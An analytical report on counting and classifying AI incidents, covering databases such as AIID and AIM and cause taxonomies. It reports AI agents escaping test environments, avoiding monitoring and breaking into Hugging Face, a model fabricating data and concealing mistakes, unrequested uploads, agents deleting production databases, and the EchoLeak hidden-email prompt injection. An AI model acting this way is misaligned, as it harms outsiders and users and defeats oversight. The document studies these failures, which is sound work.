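These cases became public one at a time. On 26 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The reported episodes included attempts to escape test environments, avoid monitoring and take over websites.

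The total of tens of thousands covers both failed and successful break-in attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Among the exceptions, Mills mentions 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI agents leaked online and the breach of an Australian government website. By the OECD's definitions, most of the rest would be no more than hazards.

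It is also unclear what counts as one episode. The attack on Hugging Face could be one episode or 700, depending on whether investigators count attacks or agents. AISI's test produced 19 actions in 10 runs, and the AIID records them all as one incident.

Large totals are easy to reach because the companies run so many tests. Mills's sources spoke of hundreds of thousands of runs or more. If a company carries out 500,000 runs and a model does something problematic in 4% of them, that makes 20,000 episodes. With more runs, a far smaller rate is enough. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did. If one in every 10,000 contained a questionable step, there would be about 48,000 such transcripts. (This rate is only an illustration.)

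In Anthropic's adversarial tests, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs where it could not complete its task without escaping. That rate applies only to tasks of that kind, and most tasks can be solved without leaving the test environment. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 500,000 ordinary runs by 1.5% and estimate 7,500 escape attempts.

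To estimate a total, one has to multiply within each kind of test and then add the results:

total = (runs of kind A × rate in A) + (runs of kind B × rate in B) + …

Suppose that 2,000 of the 500,000 runs were adversarial and the rest were ordinary, and that the model tried to escape in one of every 100,000 ordinary runs. The adversarial runs would produce 30 attempts and the ordinary runs about 5. The total would be about 35, roughly two hundred times smaller than 7,500. A different mix would give a different total, and nobody outside the company knows the actual mix.

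In the real cases, failure rates varied widely with the conditions. In AISI's test, one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included unsanctioned actions. The other nine affected runs must have been among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about 21% of them. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated the kind of exercise that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. These figures cover different tasks and different behaviour, so they don't contradict one another, and none of them is the overall rate at which Claude misbehaves.

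The 1.5% counts only escapes, so it is not an upper limit on misbehaviour either. It would not include an agent that posted on a stranger's wiki without escaping.

### Whether a failed test is an incident

Some people would leave failures that occur in tests out of the incident record. Road accident statistics don't include cars that manufacturers crash in safety tests. AI developers likewise run security tests to find out what a model can do at its worst, and they remove safeguards that ordinary users would face, as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains. Counting each failure would also make careful developers look bad, since a company that ran ten times as many tests would report about ten times as many incidents.

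The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to report certain grave events, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but the breach began in a structured test, so the exemption might have covered it.

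The crash-test comparison fails at the same point, because a crash test happens on a closed track and Hugging Face was outside the test. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts see the 2026 cases mainly as a failure of containment, and say that basic controls could have prevented many of them. Even if the experts are right, missing controls explain only how outsiders came to be harmed.

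Contained failures can still be useful evidence. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the security tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems within days. A clear record of the May observation might not have prevented the breach, but it would have given those leaders a reason to keep the tests off.

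Test failures are weaker evidence of how often something will happen. AISI says its results show that the behaviour is possible, but that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Tests also reveal only the problems that someone thought to test for. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, and its checks before release gave no warning of the intrusions. When it later put newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave in a real system.

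The most sensible way to classify a failure is by where its effects occur, regardless of why someone started the run. A failure that stays in the test environment belongs in a record of hazards, along with the number of runs and the conditions, so that readers can calculate how often it happens. If an agent acts on people outside the test, the case is a near miss or an incident like any other, because those people never agreed to take part.

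In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and a new procedure for reporting such events. The cases fall on both sides of this line. GPT-5.6 Sol invented missing historical data and tried to conceal mistakes during training, which is a hazard. In two other cases, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. That could be a near miss, or an incident if the material was private and a stranger found it.

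## The incident databases and what their counts show

OpenAI published its six September cases itself, which is unusual. Most cases in the public collections come from news stories that an editor or software found. Each collection selects and groups these stories in its own way.

### How a case enters each collection

Anyone can send a report to the AIID through a web form. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how an editor then reviews the report and links it by hand to an incident. But Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former AIID editors.

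AIAAIC's editors also choose cases by hand from public sources. The OECD's monitor, AIM, has no editors in this sense. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software has done the following every day since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
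2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
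5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The last step can split one event into several entries or merge unrelated events into one. On 4 December 2026 AIM had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. In September a single entry combined the Hugging Face breach, the posts on the German wiki and an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit or official report months after the harm can therefore cause the same incident to be counted again.

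MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the AIID's records by cause, type of harm and severity. It adds no cases of its own, so it also lacks any that the AIID missed.

The newest collection, the Agent Incident Registry, dates from September 2026 and concentrates on AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the older databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it that established what happened. Many of the records describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without anyone coming to harm.

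The sizes in the table come from the collections themselves and from copies downloaded for two papers, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026).

| Collection | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents, including near misses | 1,505 on 17 June 2026; 1,597 on 27 July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | 2,249 on 17 June 2026 |
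| AIM | Incidents and hazards | About 19,660 on 5 December 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Relabelled AIID records | No cases of its own |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses | 487 on 5 September 2026 |

### How many incidents the records contain

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is by far the largest collection, partly because it includes hazards. Of its 17 newest entries on 5 December, 11 were hazards, including a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress and Tesla's plan to offer self-driving worldwide by 2027.

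In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC as they stood in early September, when the three held more than 20,000 records. The researchers removed the AIM entries in which they found no harm or no contribution from AI, then merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which only 2,872 came from the two hand-made collections.

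Even 9,001 is probably far too low, because the hand-made collections often miss each other's cases. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents that had the word "agent" in their titles. AIAAIC had 20 and the AIID had 16, but only six were in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same calculation here gives

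20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 incidents,

of which the two collections together had found 30.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both depend on the press, so a widely reported case is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues make the more basic point that researchers can't use duplicates to estimate how many events nobody ever disclosed.

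### Why the number of records is growing

Reported AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME. Atherton (2025), an AIID editor, lists 101 incident numbers added to the database from August to October 2025 in the series *AI Incident Roundup*. Later editions list 108 for November to January, 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July 2026. AIM had roughly 17,048 entries in mid-September, according to the OECD, and grew by about 33 a day this autumn.

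One way to think about this growth is to split the number of records into four factors:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms the press covers × share of covered harms that get into the database

Suppose that people use AI three times as much as before, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and the press covers twice as large a share of the harms. Total harm rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5) and the number of records triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), although each use has become safer.

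The evidence for more use is strong, and some of it doesn't depend on the press. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal log of faults in the services through which customers use models such as GPT-4. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the number of faults rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period. The researchers attribute this to the millions of new users. They don't report faults per user, and company policy kept them from publishing the totals.

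Total harm has very likely grown as well, since some kinds of harm were rare until recently. In MIT's tracker, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. Of the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added from May to July, 27 concern scams and impersonation and 12 concern fake or abusive sexual images. It is much harder to say whether the average use of AI has become more or less harmful, because none of these collections records how often people use the systems.

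Press attention has grown too, but the OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, so AIM's growth may partly reflect more writing about AI in general. More articles about AI companies' share prices would also lower that share, so its fall isn't evidence that AI is getting safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes by their share of coverage and finds that some are gaining attention, some are losing it, and others fluctuate.

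The last factor depends more on editors' time than on how easy it is to submit a report. In the spring, reports of fake election videos led Atherton to search the local press in Kosovo and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new numbers concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without those 15, the rise would have been from 109 to 133. Atherton also worked through older cases, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. He cautions that clusters like these don't measure how often harm occurred in a place or period. Many of the additions from February to April also came from his searches for missed cases in non-English media.

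### Counts and rates

At least six of the new AIID entries from May to July involve Waymo robotaxis, and two involve robotaxis from its competitor Zoox. Comparing how dangerous the two companies' cars are requires dividing each count by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The AIID doesn't collect mileage, so its counts don't show that Waymo's cars are three times as dangerous as Zoox's.

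Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles covered by its own cars up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

A low rate can still produce many incidents. Suppose for simplicity that comparable human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, or 270 crashes over 270 million miles. A fleet with 82% fewer would have about 49, and all 49 could go into an incident database. If the fleet then drove twice as far at the same crash rate, it would have about 97, and someone who looked only at the database might think the cars had become more dangerous.

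Waymo has an interest in a favorable result, and its figure depends on a fair comparison with human drivers, who must be driving on similar roads and whose minor crashes often go unreported. The rate also covers only injury crashes, and just one of the six AIID titles mentions an injury. In the other cases, Waymo cars reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, entered closed construction zones on freeways, got swept into a waterway in San Antonio, and caught fire after driving over a firework. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis would want to know about these cases as well as the crash rate.

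Few other AI systems have anything like a crash rate. For a chatbot, the obvious measure of exposure is the number of conversations, but only the company knows that number, and it may not know how many of them ended in harm.

Rates calculated from the database alone can be badly misleading. In the Agent Incident Registry, real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% of those about systems that need a person's approval before they act. This difference mostly reflects how people discovered the problems, so it is weak evidence for requiring approval. Kumar and colleagues point out that the approval group consists almost entirely of weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed. Only two of its records come from real-world attacks or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group.

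A single prolific source can also change the result. Across all levels of autonomy, 24% of the registry's records of actions by generative AI systems involved real harm. Without the 75 records from one security blog, the figure would be 31%.

### What companies tell investors

The databases would depend less on journalists if companies reported their own AI incidents. Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to publish annual, quarterly and occasional reports about their business, so Chincholikar and Chawla looked for AI incidents in them. Of the AIID's cases from 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to one of 21 listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of these. They then searched the company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

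Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings as specific events. Another three appeared through a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278, the filings had only general language about the kind of technology or harm involved, and for 22 they had nothing relevant. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. To check their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed. When they reconsidered borderline cases, they moved one more incident, involving General Motors, into the specific group, so five may be the better number.

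The seven cases with a specific or legal disclosure mostly involved large financial effects or formal legal action. Zillow, the property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business.

The companies may not have broken the law. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's bad advice rarely affects the value of a company as large as Alphabet. In a larger sample, Allmendinger and colleagues similarly found that companies had themselves reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation, which are spread across society and seldom give any one person a claim against the company.

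Securities filings are therefore a poor substitute for the press. They also can't show how many incidents the press missed, because both research teams started from databases built on news reports and other public accounts. Chincholikar and Chawla had to leave out another 398 AIID incidents because the records named no identifiable organisation. Neither study covered private companies, including OpenAI.

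### Harms that nobody notices

A journalist can't report a failure that nobody has noticed, and AI failures seem to be especially hard to notice automatically. In the Microsoft services that Chen and colleagues studied, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services. Automatic monitors caught the rest. (These "incidents" are faults in a service, such as slow responses, and most of them presumably did the public no harm.)

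Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of software. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm when more than 4% of the calls to a service fail within an hour. If a chatbot returns a fluent but false answer, the call has still succeeded, so this kind of monitor doesn't raise an alarm. A person has to read the answer and recognise that it is wrong. Making the monitors more sensitive isn't an easy solution, since false alarms were already more common for the AI services (11.0%, compared with 3.8%).

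The data end in February 2024, and monitors may have improved since then. The 38.3% is a share of the faults that were eventually detected, so it does not measure how many went unnoticed.

Outside a company's own systems, AI incidents may go unmonitored. According to one AIID entry, Google's earthquake alert system underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Someone who receives no warning has little reason to suspect a software failure, and the AIID added the case only in 2026. Another entry concerns Eightfold AI's hiring software, which allegedly scored job applicants in secret. Applicants who never learn about their scores can't complain that the scores were unfair. Even organisations with technical staff can miss an attack, as Anthropic found when it contacted two of the companies its models had broken into.

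### Technical causes and who takes responsibility

Several researchers have criticised the AIID for the lack of technical detail in its news reports, which has become more obvious with agents. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Other developers would want to know what access the agent had, and why the freeze was only an instruction when a technical block could have enforced it, but news reports often leave out such details. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare incidents by whether the agent needed approval or ran in the background, but the reports were so inconsistent that the researchers could only sort the cases into low and high autonomy. Kumar and colleagues had to drop agents' access privileges from their analysis for the same reason. The AIID's team once planned to have experts label incidents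 with likely technical causes, but by March 2025 no incident had such a label.

Richards and colleagues accept the criticism but reply that news reports are still good evidence of who takes responsibility after a failure and who doesn't. They examined the 48 incidents for which the AIID had recorded a public response. They also compared similar incidents that did and did not lead to a response.

The study did not find more accountability when it was clear who built and ran the system. Many incidents in which a large technology company both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for action, including calls for new laws, followed incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible, mostly deepfakes. There was also tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead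 of a blog post.

The reply is a convincing reason to keep the records, but the original criticism still stands, because a developer who wants to prevent another deleted database needs the technical details. The evidence about responsibility also depends on the press. When the AIID has no response on record, the company may have said nothing or apologised to the victim privately, or no reporter may have followed up.

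## How the causes of AI failures are classified

In 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent, which was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job on a test version of the company's software. It deleted the data with an access token, a kind of password for software, that someone had issued for managing internet domains. Wang and colleagues recount that the token also allowed its holder to delete live data, although nobody had made this obvious.

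Several explanations of the loss are true. The database would have survived if the model had not tried to delete it, if the token had worked only for domains, or if the software had made the agent wait for a person's approval. Backups that the token could not reach would have made the deletion much less serious, though they would not have prevented it. What people call "the cause" tends to depend on what they can change. Anthropic can train the model differently, the hosting company can issue narrower tokens, and PocketOS can keep its backups somewhere else.

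A scheme for classifying causes needs to allow more than one cause per incident. It is most useful when people can use it to find other incidents that the same change would have prevented. It also has to separate facts from guesses, because outsiders can rarely examine the AI system. Two people who read the same reports should assign the same labels. No existing scheme does all of this well.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

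Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a scheme for incidents that outsiders know only from public reports. Its name is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), and annotators work from what is easiest to know towards what is hardest:

1. They read the reports and label the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition.
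2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what technology those systems used.
3. They combine this with expert knowledge to label the technology, for example a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots.
4. They look up incidents with a similar goal and technology, and label the likely technical causes.

Each label is either "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a "known" label almost certainly applies and a "potential" one probably does. Annotators can also attach the passage that supports a label and explain their reasoning.

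Pittaras and McGregor found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents. Of all the labels, 51% were "potential" rather than "known". That percentage includes the labels for goals, which are nearly always known. If every goal label was "known", about 61% of the labels for technologies and causes were "potential".

The most common "known" causes in the AIID are now generalisation failure (68 incidents), roughly a model doing badly on inputs unlike its training examples, and unsafe exposure or access (47). (The AIID still lacked expert cause labels in March 2025, but those were apparently part of a separate plan.) A cause counts as "known" if an annotator felt nearly certain of it, even if nobody inspected the system. The method can also reinforce mistakes. If an annotator wrongly blames biased data for one chatbot's insults, the next annotator will find that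 label when looking up similar chatbots.

### Entity, intent and timing

MIT's causal scheme is much simpler. Researchers built it to sort predicted risks, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker also applies it to incidents. It has three parts:

- *Entity*: whether an AI system, a human or something else was the main cause
- *Intent*: whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal
- *Timing*: whether the harm arose before or after deployment, which here means use by end users rather than just developers

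The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents, which software labelled. An AI system was the main cause in 699 and a human in 281. The harm was unintentional in 560 and intentional in 416. Timing hardly distinguishes the cases, since 958 (97%) arose after deployment.

At least 127 incidents must be classified as both "AI" and "intentional", because 416 are intentional but only 281 have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other". Many of these may be scams in which a person wanted the harm and an AI system produced the fake voice or picture, but the scheme has no label for whose intention it was. An annotator could also blame a biased model on either the AI or its developer, because choosing poor training data counts as a human cause.

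### CSET's six harm mechanisms

Hoffmann classifies incidents by *harm mechanism*, the kind of process that leads from an AI system's deployment to harm. Three of her six mechanisms are intentional:

- **Harm by design**: both the developer and the user intend harm.
- **AI misuse**: only the user intends harm. In 2023, for instance, people on the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice software to make hateful recordings in celebrities' voices.
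- **Attacks on AI systems**: an attacker interferes with the system, for example by wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failure**: the system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output. An algorithm in Arkansas that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme.
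- **Failure of human oversight**: the people who should catch a bad output don't do so.
- **Integration harm**: a system that works as intended has harmful side effects in the place where somebody put it.

Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already reviewed. CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the AIID had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023, so she drew a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still applied. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In another 48 cases she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders did not know whether the offender had built a harmful model or abused an ordinary one.

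Because of sampling error alone, the share of AI failures in the whole database could be anywhere from about 38% to 51%. The share among all AI harms worldwide could be quite different, since the database relies on press reports. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too few integration harms, which are less newsworthy than deepfakes.

Hoffmann also found that most incidents were unintentional, but this partly reflects how she handled unclear cases. Intention is a matter of degree, and some developers are careless about harm they could easily have foreseen. She classed such borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent.

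### ShotSpotter in Chicago

One of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm is ShotSpotter, a system for detecting gunfire. Microphones on buildings and streetlights pick up sounds, machine-learning software identifies likely gunshots and locates them, and a human reviewer checks the recording before the police get an alert. Between January 2017 and May 2018, Chicago introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts. Dispatchers gave the alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls.

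In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) studied how ShotSpotter affected the police response to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Districts received ShotSpotter at different times, so the economists could compare the change in response times in districts that had it with the change over the same period in districts that did not. This removes the effect of anything that slowed the police across the whole city, but it assumes that the districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. For these calls, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

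An earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), puts the delays at about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival. The likely reason it gives is that ShotSpotter alerts used up officers' time, with around 70 dispatches a day and about 20 minutes spent on each investigation. Consistent with this, the delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts. The dispatch figure is more reliable because about 45% of the arrival times were missing.

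Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. Police then responded to the most urgent calls not involving gunshots 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had had sensors, according to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reports that response times fell across the city, but faster in those areas.

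This analysis compares the six months before the switch-off, a spring and summer, with the six months after, an autumn and winter. Some of the most violent parts of the city had ShotSpotter, and they may get more relief in the colder months than quieter areas do. It would also be surprising if removing the system saved twice as much time as introducing it had added. The project's leader, Robert Vargas, has acknowledged he did not set out to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

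Calls about matters other than gunfire are the right ones to study for integration harm. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, objects that Vargas should have looked at calls about gunfire. That is a reasonable point about whether ShotSpotter does its job, and research described by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, found that it did speed up responses to gunfire.

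It is less certain that ShotSpotter worked as intended. The company reported 97% accuracy for 2019 to 2021, but no one had tested this independently when Topper and Ferrazares wrote their draft, and the National Institute of Justice notes that not every alert can be confirmed. If officers were responding to false alarms, part of the delay came from AI failure. But even a perfect detector would have taken up officers' time, because it would also have sent them to gunfire that no one reported. By one estimate, people report only about 12% of gunfire.

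### Causes of failures in AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted their framework from the methods that investigators use for human error in fields such as aviation. They look for three kinds of cause:

- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the developer's standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that connects the model to its users and tools.
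- *Contextual factors* belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access, or a web page that contains hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent notices information, interprets it, makes a decision or carries it out. The term covers only flaws that people can observe in the agent's behaviour, and does not imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. For example, the reward developers use in training is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to put such a factor in whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

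The framework was applied to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was software that failed to filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving, and the contextual factor was the malicious email. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have misidentified the hidden text as a user's request, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway.

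Deciding between these would require records that Microsoft has not published. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what an agent received, wrote and did, along with details of its tools and any recent changes to the system. Such records could make a diagnosis much more specific. For example, an annotator using GMF attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". With full records, an investigator might discover that the bias came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Logs still have limits, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

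### One incident under four schemes

The table applies each scheme to the PocketOS deletion, using the labels that seem to fit the public facts best.

| Scheme | Likely labels | What they reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Code generation; transformer; unsafe exposure or access (all known). Generalisation failure (potential) | A technical weakness that other coding tools may share | The lack of an approval step |
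| MIT's causal scheme | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | Nobody wanted the deletion | The token and the backups. A false face match would get the same three labels |
| CSET's mechanisms | AI failure, perhaps with a failure of human oversight | People as well as software may have failed | Which part of the software failed |
| Ezell and colleagues | System: scaffolding that did not block the deletion. Context: a token with too much access. Cognitive: a bad decision | Separate remedies for the toolmaker, the token's issuer and the model's developer | Why the model chose to delete, unless someone has the logs |

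The agent afterwards wrote "I violated every principle I was given", but this is only more text from the model and doesn't establish why the model ran the command.

### Failures between people and agents

None of the four schemes has a standard label for how much time a person had to intervene. Wang and colleagues focus on such questions. They searched 3,754 records in the AIID and AIAAIC by product name, the label "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its interactions with people.

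Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not picked up, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, so the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the total.

Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. They revised the groups more than 16 times and ended up with 12 *failure modes*, several of which can apply to the same incident. They also recorded the agent's autonomy, which was low if a person took part at each step and high if the agent made and acted on decisions by itself.

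| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Agent goes beyond what the user asked for | 261 | 91 |
| | Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | Unclear that it is an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| | User cannot easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | User cannot see what it is doing | 38 | 19 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
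| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective way to repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts from its intended role | 56 | 13 |
| | User becomes emotionally or mentally dependent | 54 | 5 |
| | Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |

The study uses "agent" broadly, to include chatbots such as ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Alexa, and 453 of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy. Some of the modes are consequences more than causes. For instance, damage that nobody can repair makes an incident worse after something else has started it.

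Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends on how people set up the agent as well as on its model. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to report what it found, he would have received a list. The argument is plausible, but the study did not test the same model on the same task with different setups. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also more recent, so newer products or changes in press coverage may explain some of the differences.

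### Agreement, overlap and age

To check their labels, two of the researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters for rare labels. Suppose that two people each apply a label to 10% of incidents. If they chose the incidents at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly on incidents that neither labelled. If they actually agree 95% of the time, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72.

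Agreement between Wang and colleagues' two raters ranged from 0.74 for drifting behaviour to 0.93 for unclear roles. These values are high, but the raters had developed the definitions together over months, or at least many rounds, and newcomers would probably agree less. Two raters can also agree on a mistake if they rely on the same inaccurate news story. Neither Hoffmann nor Pittaras and McGregor report a comparable figure, so it is hard to know how many of their labels a second person would have chosen.

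Some disagreement about how to classify incidents is legitimate. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. According to the database's *List of taxonomies* page, each scheme's contributors are responsible for it. None of the schemes covers the whole database, and CSET's older harm labels covered only 214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024.

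Overlapping categories cause a different problem. The counts for Hoffmann's mechanisms add up to more than 200 because attacks often make misuse possible and weak oversight often accompanies AI failure. Assigning each incident to only one category would make the totals simpler but hide fixable causes. MIT's scheme allows only one label for each of its three parts, so very different incidents can get the same labels.

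Categories also become outdated as AI technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that under a scheme based on the technologies in use before transformers, most incidents would now fall under "other". GMF's annotators can add new labels, but older incidents won't have them unless someone relabels those incidents. The AIID's GMF page still lists 37 incidents with autonomous driving as a known goal and only one with code generation as a potential goal.

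The agent breaches of 2026 are also hard to classify under the other schemes. CSET would presumably class the attack on Hugging Face as an AI failure, the same category it would use for software that matched a blurred photograph to the wrong man. Under MIT's definitions, the break-in was arguably intentional because the agents were pursuing a goal, even though OpenAI did not intend it. It was also pre-deployment, because only the developer was using the agents. The timing label may become more useful if tests continue to harm outsiders.

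### Whether more capable models do more harm

Hoffmann argues that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with the capability of models, and that how people design, test and use a system matters more. She supports this with examples rather than a calculated correlation. Many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose systems, such as the Arkansas care algorithm, so harm doesn't require an advanced model. To show how risk changes with capability, researchers would need the number of harms per use for weaker and stronger systems, but the databases don't record use.

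Too little capability is a common problem. In the MIT labels, 253 of the 988 incidents fall under "lack of capability or robustness". A better model might have prevented some of these.

The agent breaches show the opposite relationship, since a model that could not find and exploit software weaknesses could not have broken into Hugging Face, however badly OpenAI had isolated it. But capability alone doesn't explain who gets attacked. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents running on Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than those running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another advanced model.

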